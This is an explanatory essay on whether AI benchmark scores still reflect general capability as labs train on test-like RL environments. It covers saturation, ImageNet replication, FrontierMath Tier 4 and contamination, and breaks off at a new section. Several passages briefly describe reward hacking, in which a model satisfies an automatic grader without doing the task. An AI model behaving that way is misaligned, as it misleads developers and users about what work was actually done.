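# Do AI benchmark scores still measure general capability when labs train on tasks that resemble the tests?

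## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, investors and policymakers read the scores as a summary of what the model can do. These readers mainly want to know about the model's general capability, which is its ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including ones for which nobody prepared it. Nobody observes this ability directly. Developers now also train models on many practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmarks, so it has become unclear how well a high score still indicates general capability.

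Even in a simple benchmark, the questions are distinct from the ability they are meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to the word problems) and a metric (whether the answer matches the correct one exactly). Nobody needs a machine to solve those particular problems, so the score matters only as evidence about the many other problems that someone could have written. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a sceptical essay on language model benchmarks, argues that a high score means little unless it gives a good estimate of performance on related tasks outside the test.

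What a benchmark score shows depends on what one is willing to assume. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out the inferences a score can support, starting with the narrowest, which is from the test questions to further questions from the same source. It requires that the model has had no contact with the test data, that the questions are independent draws from a single population, and that there are enough of them. The last condition is usually easy to meet, since 10,000 questions are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point. A broader inference is from one benchmark to other benchmarks of the same task, and a still broader one is to the task in general, such as image classification. Another is to usefulness in some application. These last three inferences each need further assumptions, which a larger test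 does not justify.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because they too test for things they cannot see, such as intelligence or personality. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A perfect score does not establish construct validity. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that a diligent scholar and a printed answer key would both get 100% on the same exam.

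Real benchmarks have failed in much this way. Schlangen's *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) describes the first large dataset for visual question answering, which asks models questions about pictures. Models that weren't shown the pictures still performed competitively, because the wording of the questions gave away many of the answers. The choice of questions can mislead too. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

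Benchmark designers have not consistently checked for such problems. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

A more direct check is whether tests of the same thing agree with each other more than with tests of different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Among capability benchmarks, two tests with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often agreed as closely as two tests with the same label. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, were closer to rankings on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests. These results may mean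 that the labels are unreliable, or that many capability tests measure one common ability. The second reading would support inferring general capability from scores, but correlation alone does not establish it, since labs could also be preparing their models for the tests in similar ways.

Another objection would apply however well a benchmark was designed. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue that any benchmark is finite and specific, so it cannot stand for "language understanding" as a whole, let alone general ability. They compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to display everything in the world. They are right about what a benchmark contains, but a finite sample can still carry information about what lies outside it, as opinion polls do. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg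 and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its average performance over a whole distribution of tasks, without assuming that a hidden trait called intelligence lies behind it. A benchmark can then be treated as a sample of those tasks. The difficulty is in choosing the distribution and judging whether the benchmark resembles a fair draw from it.

### Level, ranking and trend

People use benchmark scores to support three kinds of claims, about level (how good a model is, such as that it solves 80% of problems of a given kind), ranking (which of two models is better), and trend (how fast models improve). These are easy to confuse because a single chart of scores over time seems to show all three. But any one of them can be false while the others are true.

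A benchmark can show that every model performs poorly without reliably ranking them, as happened in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Freiesleben and Zezulka use as a case study. Some 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. All of them did badly. The best model for school grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When the organisers redrew the test sample at random, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time, so the order of finish was largely noise.

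The best evidence on level and trend comes from image recognition, but the history of shared tests starts with speech recognition. Until the late 1980s AI had no shared way to measure progress, and DARPA, its American military funder, had grown tired of promises. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how a DARPA programme manager, Charles Wayne, made common test data a condition of the agency's speech recognition work. The TIMIT dataset, released as a prototype on CD-ROM in 1988, held 6,300 recorded utterances and was divided into one part for training and another for testing, a split that became standard. Researchers at first objected to a test twice a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour.

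Under this arrangement, Schlangen notes, the benchmark supplied both the training data and the test, so a score showed how well a learning method could pick up a task from a given dataset, not what a finished system could do. He compares this to a school that drills its pupils for one test. However, every method was trained on the same data.

ImageNet was the most influential benchmark of this kind. In its yearly competition, held from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. By then researchers had been tuning their models against the same test images for years, so the models were no longer independent of the test data, as they should be, and many suspected that part of the progress wasn't real.

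Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by making the test again. They took photographs from the same website and the same period, gave paid labellers the same instructions, and ran old and new models on 10,000 fresh images. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models barely changed. AlexNet, the network whose 2012 victory had started the boom in deep learning, came 64th on the old images and 64th on the new ones. Across all the models the relation was close to a straight line:

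new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The most important result is that each point gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, that gain should have been less than a point, and the later models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were a little harder, and they could recover nearly the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidate images. Accuracy therefore fell even on a careful copy of the test, but the models' ranking and the trend of improvement held.

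The trend later weakened. Roughly a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one as correct. Beyer and colleagues, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), collected better labels and scored a range of models against them. For the weaker half of the models, gains on the old labels came with solid gains on the new ones. Among the stronger models, the two sets of gains were less closely related, although the ranking stayed broadly intact. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Recht and colleagues had copied the original labelling procedure, including its quirks. A model that had learned those quirks would have kept its advantage on their images.

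### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, writes that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test data away, but they put it on the internet and competed over it for a decade. Hardt also accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, including that they reward gaming, narrow the field's aims and give a skewed picture of ability.

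Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracies do not. The order of models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely matched their order on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carried over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Someone choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better, so a benchmark that ranks models correctly still helps a field progress, even if its accuracies are wrong. Hardt attributes this mostly to luck. The evidence comes from image classifiers that had all trained on the same data.

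Large language models train on huge scrapes of the internet, and outsiders do not know what was in them. Saxon and colleagues describe how researchers stopped training a model on each benchmark's own practice set and simply gave it the questions. Many took success as stronger evidence of general ability, since nobody had deliberately trained the model for the test. But a model that has read much of the internet may have seen a lot of similar material, and some models may have seen far more than others. Hardt's essay compares the problem to judging two students, a better one who prepared little and a worse one who crammed. Hardt also notes a weakness in averaging scores over many tasks, which is that adding weak models to a popular multi-task ranking can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers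 today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

### A score as capability plus preparation

The two students can be turned into a small model. Suppose that

score = general capability + preparation for that test

where preparation means whatever raises the score on this test and does nothing for other tests. Let model A have a capability of 60 and no preparation, and model B a capability of 55 and 10 points of preparation.

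| | Capability | Preparation | Score on the prepared test | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 65 | 55 |

Model B outscores the other model 65 to 60 on the test it was prepared for but trails it 55 to 60 on everything else, so anyone who chooses by the published score will pick the weaker model.

Preparation distorts the level, ranking and trend under different conditions. B's level is too high by its 10 points of preparation. The ranking flips only when the difference in preparation (10) is larger than the difference in capability (5), so with 4 points of preparation B would still have ranked below A. Growing preparation exaggerates the trend. If B's successor has a capability of 56 and 19 points of preparation, it scores 75, which is 10 points higher than B even though its capability is only 1 point higher.

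The same arithmetic explains why the ImageNet rankings were so stable. If shared training data or an easy set of images raises every model's score by about the same amount, that amount cancels when we compare the models. The arithmetic also suggests a remedy, which Hardt favours, of giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. If that brings both A and B to 10 points of preparation, A scores 70 and B scores 65. This corrects the ranking, but the scores are still inflated.

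Research on human testing offers some support for treating preparation as a separate quantity. Fodor cites findings that coaching people on parts of an IQ test raises their scores on those parts and makes the test a worse predictor of how they do at other things. But the model is crude. It treats capability as a single number, which is itself an empirical claim, and it fully separates preparation from capability, although practice for a test may teach an AI system something it can use elsewhere. Any such gain counts as capability by the definition above, and only an experiment on other tasks can show how large it is.

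A benchmark score can fail to reflect capability for several reasons. Once two models both score close to 100, the test can no longer distinguish them. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) write in the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that the leading benchmarks had largely reached this point by the middle of 2026. Test questions can also leak into the training data, so that a model recalls answers it would not have worked out. Even without a leak, developers who know what kind of question is coming can raise a score by training for it. A model that learns by trial and error in a simulated workspace may acquire skills that work only there. A model may also find a way to satisfy the grader, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, without doing the task.

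## How benchmarks stop separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, became saturated in under three years. When it came out in November 2023, the best model, GPT-4, scored 38.8%. By late 2025 the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, according to leaderboard data in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement listed six models from three companies with scores between 92.6% and 96.0%, each within 1.1 points of the next.

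### Why differences shrink near the ceiling

The questions in a test vary in difficulty. A weak model answers only the easiest ones. A middling model faces many questions at the edge of its ability, so a small improvement turns many wrong answers into right ones. Near the top few such questions remain, and the same improvement gains little. If we plot score against ability, the result is an S-shaped curve, which psychologists who design tests often write as

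chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each score also has sampling error, because a different set of similar questions would have given a slightly different result. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1 percentage point at 95% accuracy on 500 questions. If two models at this level have independent errors, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points. The scores must then differ by about 2.7 points (1.96 standard errors) to be distinguishable at the usual 95% confidence level.

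Sampling error also shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the gaps between models shrink faster. The table shows six hypothetical models answering 500 equally difficult questions, with each model one unit of ability above the last.

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gap to the model below (points) | Gap needed to tell them apart (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 5.9 |
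| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The step from the fifth model to the sixth is as large as any other, but the test can no longer detect it.

A benchmark with four times as many questions would have half the margin of error. Seeing each model's individual answers would also help. Both models usually face the same questions, so an analyst can look only at those on which they disagree. If one model gets ten questions right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse never happens, that is strong evidence of a difference, even though their scores on a 500-question test differ by only 2 percentage points. Developers mostly publish totals, which don't allow this comparison.

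Neither remedy helps with wrong answer keys. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so the last five points on a chart that runs to 100% aren't room for improvement. A model can score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong keys, either because it makes the same mistakes as the test writers or because it has seen their answers.

Errors on this scale are common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rechecked a random sample of its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate it considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks. Coding tests use a program to check solutions, and that program can also be wrong. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, that the checks rejected working solutions in many of the tasks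 that models often failed.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to measure how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far from that level, they call it stagnation. The definition doesn't include human performance, because a benchmark may still separate models that all do better than people.

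To put a number on this, they take the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard and divide it by its standard error. Calling the result R, they compute

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when there is no gap between the top models' scores and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, giving an index of 0.92.

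The study drew on 61 reports that major developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025. It included text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of the reports, plus others added to fill gaps, for a total of 60. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size, languages and who wrote the questions. Of the 60, 29 were highly saturated, and 14 of those had a saturation index of 0.9 or more.

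Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a regression on all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Saturation did not differ between multiple-choice tests and tests with free-form answers. English-only benchmarks appeared more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.

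The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index accounts for test size. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 500 questions count as about 22. This makes the standard errors on such a test nearly five times as large. With the real number of questions, the same formula gives MATH-500 an index of 0.14, which they would class as low. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, counts as highly saturated even though its first and fifth models are 3.9 points apart on 1,000 problems. That gap is 2.9 standard errors under ordinary sampling error, enough to tell the models apart. When Akhtar and colleagues used the real sizes, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than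 for counting how many are saturated.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, so the 29 include benchmarks that nobody has come close to solving. The link with test size is also partly built into the index, because adding questions reduces the standard error, which lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

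For benchmark designers, the most important conclusions Akhtar and colleagues report are that benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation for longer and that keeping the test data private made no difference. The evidence for both is thin. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but the types of curation differed considerably in age, and the body of the paper says only that expert design "may improve robustness". The paper gives ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as one example of a durable benchmark, but by September 2026, in OpenAI's results, five leading models scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version and between 89.2% and 95.0% on its second.

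The study compares 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. If hiding the questions halved the share of benchmarks that saturate, from a half to a quarter, we would expect one of the four private benchmarks to be saturated instead of two. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. So although the study shows that private benchmarks can saturate, it includes too few of them to rule out that privacy makes a difference.

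### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is mostly private and was written by experts, yet its hardest section saturated very quickly, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 because older mathematics tests such as GSM8K no longer separated the leading models. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent some weeks on research and condensed it into a question with an answer that a computer could check. At the time, the best model scored about 5%, and all models together had solved three problems, partly by relying on correct assumptions they had not justified. Epoch AI wrote that some of the problems might defeat AI for decades.

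GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in a later round of testing, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The record then rose to 19%, and to 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In the September 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The test changed between the 38% and 83% scores. OpenAI had found more errors than expected, so Epoch AI used two AI models to flag suspect problems and had mathematicians check them. It released a corrected version on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of all FrontierMath problems were faulty, compared with an original estimate of 5%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a flawless mathematician would have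 scored 62% on the original 50 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% may therefore have been much closer to the highest achievable score than it appeared, and the corrections may explain some of the later jump to 83%. The rise from 83.0% to 97.6% took place entirely on the corrected version.

Epoch AI called Tier 4 saturated once every problem had been solved at least once, counting all attempts by all models. A benchmark could meet that standard while individual models still scored very differently. The scores cover the 41 problems that Epoch AI has not published. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of them, and the 87.8% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 corresponds to 36, so the lead of almost ten points amounts to four problems. Even if Astra solved everything that Fable did and four more, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided split one time in eight. For the earlier Claude Fable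 5, 量子位 gives 90.2% and OpenAI 87.8%, a difference of one problem. Tier 4 does still separate Astra from weaker models such as Claude Opus 5, which solved 30.

### What saturation leaves open

A benchmark can saturate because models became more capable or because developers prepared them better for it, and the published scores look the same either way. Once scores are near the ceiling, they can't rise much further even if models keep improving, so a saturated benchmark can understate progress as well as exaggerate it.

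A benchmark's age does not show why it is saturated, because developers have had longer to prepare for an older benchmark and models have also had longer to improve since it came out. Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that developers repeatedly optimise for the same fixed target, but they acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause. They also note that if a benchmark is valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task.

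Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the headline score, and some exists for Tier 4. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, but practice on similar problems could have raised both figures. Other evidence comes from Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem. Pantone said that earlier models had tended to look for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to the one Pantone had in mind.

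Results on open problems are stronger evidence that mathematical capability rose, because developers had no answers to train on. Adamczewski and Bloom mention two such results from 2026 in *FrontierMath Erdős*: an AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5 in July. They also gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved only two of these harder problems, and the other four systems solved none.

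The gap between old and new tests is larger in computer security. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected the results, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra stayed ahead, but both models' original scores were poor guides to their performance on new flaws. Preparation for the older test may explain some of the drop, though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

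## How labs train on environments that resemble tests

A developer can prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the questions. One of the main ways is to train it in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workspaces with tasks and an automatic grader. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since extended the method to many kinds of computer work, and newer benchmarks test much of the same work.

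### Inside an environment

One of Barber and Denain's examples is a code repository with a bug. The environment contains a copy of the project from before the fix, along with an operating system and tools. The model is prompted to repair the bug and can read files, edit code and run commands. When it finishes, the grader runs the project's tests. The reward is 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has the same design.

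Software can mass-produce training tasks that resemble benchmark tasks. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe how SWE-rebench, a large collection of coding tasks, was built. The process starts with 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to 30,000 public projects, and keeps those that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each project. The software then runs the tests with and without the human fix, and keeps the task only if the fix makes every failing test pass and breaks nothing else. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. Kourabi and Patel expect that labs build training tasks in much the same way. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

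For office work, builders clone the software. In a clone of Excel, the task might be to make a pivot table that shows revenue by region. The model works in the spreadsheet, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One clone can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment usually contains just one.

Larger environments combine several programs. Surge AI, a data company, describes one where a task can involve a web browser, an Excel reader, a file system and a calendar, and generally takes at least 25 steps. Its grader checks each requirement separately, so an attempt that meets 8 of 10 requirements can earn partial credit. When no simple program can check the result, as with a legal memo, experts write a marking scheme and a language model applies it. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the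 grader without doing the task.

A developer can use any of these environments as a benchmark by only recording the score, or as training material by also using the score to update the model. In Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, says that graders work "either for evals or for training". Surge AI calls its office simulation both an environment and a benchmark. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments for both testing and training, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

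### How attempts become a learning signal

In a widely used family of methods, the best known of which is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts the same task several times and the training software compares the results. Each attempt receives an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

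Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. The software changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, by an amount that depends on the advantage. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes have a stronger effect.

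Nobody has to tell the model how to solve the task, but the reward also doesn't indicate why an attempt succeeded. Careful analysis of the problem may be more common among successful attempts, and so may a habit that happens to suit this particular grader. Training reinforces both, so the same update can improve general capability and prepare the model for one kind of test.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. Builders therefore try to match the difficulty of tasks to the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, a model has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Partial credit also helps, because two failed attempts can then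 receive different scores.

Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. At that rate, most groups of eight attempts still contain both successes and failures, but the model has less left to gain. Jerry Wu, who runs a startup that sells simulated financial work, estimates that its environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful to the leading labs (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

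Training tasks, like benchmarks, become less useful once models can solve nearly all of them. If the best models score 20 or 30% on a new benchmark, similar tasks are probably at a good level of difficulty for training. Labs therefore have the most reason to build tasks like a benchmark's when the benchmark is most informative.

### Who builds environments, and what they cost

Barber and Denain found that specialised startups, older data companies such as Mercor and Surge AI, and the labs' own teams build environments. Software companies that partner with labs, such as Shopify and Stripe, probably help too. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups building environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees.

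Most interviewees who discussed prices said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000, though rare software tasks reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to Kourabi and Patel. A faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. Contracts often cost six or seven figures a quarter, and a lab that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

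Labs can spend more on computing for a task than on the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments, that labs spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. Mechanize argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that mass-produced tasks tend to be less varied and to give weaker learning signals. The company has an interest in that conclusion. Computing costs also vary widely. Foody describes a run with 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing, or less than $300 per task.

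Labs buy environments mainly for training. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that training environments are now far more plentiful than benchmarks.

Environments for code and mathematics came first, because their answers are easy to check. Coding remains a major source of demand, but one interviewee thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. The main growth area was office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Later investments fit that account. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a startup called Plato raised $16 million in October 2026 to build simulated jobs. Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and bought Deeptune,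 whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

Total spending on environments is harder to establish. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's spending in the tens of millions of dollars a year and forecast that labs' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave Anthropic spending less than half the amount it had reportedly discussed. Wing VC invests in Bespoke Labs, so it has no obvious reason to understate the market, but its estimate covers only coding and computer use.

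More recent figures show rapid growth, but they also cover data other than environments. Foody's interviewer at Sequoia Capital said Mercor's annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Foody said some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, the price he mentions for legal tasks, one such order would cost $100 million a month, more than half of Mercor's revenue, so the typical task probably costs much less. Shao reports that nearly half of the new data-training projects at Scale AI, another data company, involve environments.

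The market extends to China. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though nobody has separated out the share for environments. Chinese labs also buy raw data within China. According to Huxiu's report on the Chinese data industry, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $150 to $450) for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a piece of work.

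### How closely training can resemble a test

Training tasks can resemble a benchmark in several ways, and the kind of resemblance affects how to interpret a higher score. The table lists them roughly from closest to loosest, although one task can match a test in several ways at once.

| What training and test share | Example of training | What else could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Software project | Other bugs from the same code repository | Familiarity with that project's code |
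| Task template and grader | New cases in the same format, with the same marking | Knowing what the grader rewards |
| Tools | Different tasks in the same simulated programs | Knowing how those programs behave |
| Occupation | Banking tasks in other formats and programs | Knowledge of banking |
| Broad skill | Mathematics problems before a coding test | Little that is specific to the test |

The best-documented case of training tasks that share a benchmark's template comes from Mercor, which makes both. Its *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each set in a simulated company with documents, email and chat. The best of eight models scored 24.0%. Mercor also sells 1,928 training tasks, which its *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes as having "the same shape" as the benchmark, although they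 share no prompts or simulated companies with it. When Mercor trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on these tasks, the model's success rate on the benchmark rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

Earlier runs had similar results. Training on fewer than 1,000 matching tasks nearly doubled another open model's score (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026). After training on almost 2,000 tasks, GLM-4.7 rose from 17th to 4th place on Mercor's leaderboard (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). No test questions leaked in the September run, so its gains came from learning something about this kind of work or this kind of test. Mercor also reports gains on a different set of agent tasks, which suggests that preparing for the test's template does not fully explain the improvement. But a buyer could not tell from GLM-4.7's old and new ranks how much of the rise would carry over to other work.

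Mercor's account also shows why shared tools matter. Before training, its engineers found faults in the simulated office, including a PowerPoint tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. They fixed these and added help such as a prompt to retry after a badly formed command. The changes raised the average reward of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor estimates that one pass through the training tasks would have produced about the same gain in the unrepaired office. A model can therefore substantially raise its score by learning to handle a particular set of tools, without getting better at law or consulting.

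Halluminate, Wu's startup, models its training environments on an occupation and sometimes more closely on a test. Shao says it tests models on financial tasks to find their weaknesses, then builds training environments to address those weaknesses. Its August 2026 benchmark had 88 tasks on checking a company before buying it, and the best of seven models averaged 51%. Wu says that four of the five leading American labs with closed models are paying customers. It is unclear from the public account whether they are buying practice that closely matches the benchmark or practice on much broader financial work.

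Training tasks can resemble a benchmark even when a lab isn't trying to raise its score, because environment builders and benchmark designers both imitate real work, often with help from the same experts. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that the creators of widely used benchmarks were the best people to write training tasks. In some cases, though, the score is an explicit aim. Foody says that customers want to reach the front of "a given leaderboard", and that Mercor uses that goal to work out the number and price of the tasks. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), which relies on unnamed insiders and a blog, describes Chinese data firms that publish a deliberately difficult benchmark and then sell developers matching training data.

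Outsiders usually cannot tell which rows of the table apply to the leading closed models. Most startups keep their environments secret and sell them under exclusive contracts. Labs build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. One founder told Barber and Denain that even the sellers often do not know how labs use the environments they buy. A lab that trained on other bugs from the projects in SWE-bench Verified could publish the same score as a lab that trained only on private code, and readers could not tell which was which.

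## Leaked questions and synthetic data modelled on tests

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain test questions, their answers or close copies of them. Training on other bugs from a benchmark's software projects does not count. Contamination often happens by accident, because benchmark designers publish their questions online and developers train models on text from the web. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes two other routes. Designers often build questions from material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. Developers may also store the questions that researchers send to a model during testing, and train later models on them.

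### Exact copies

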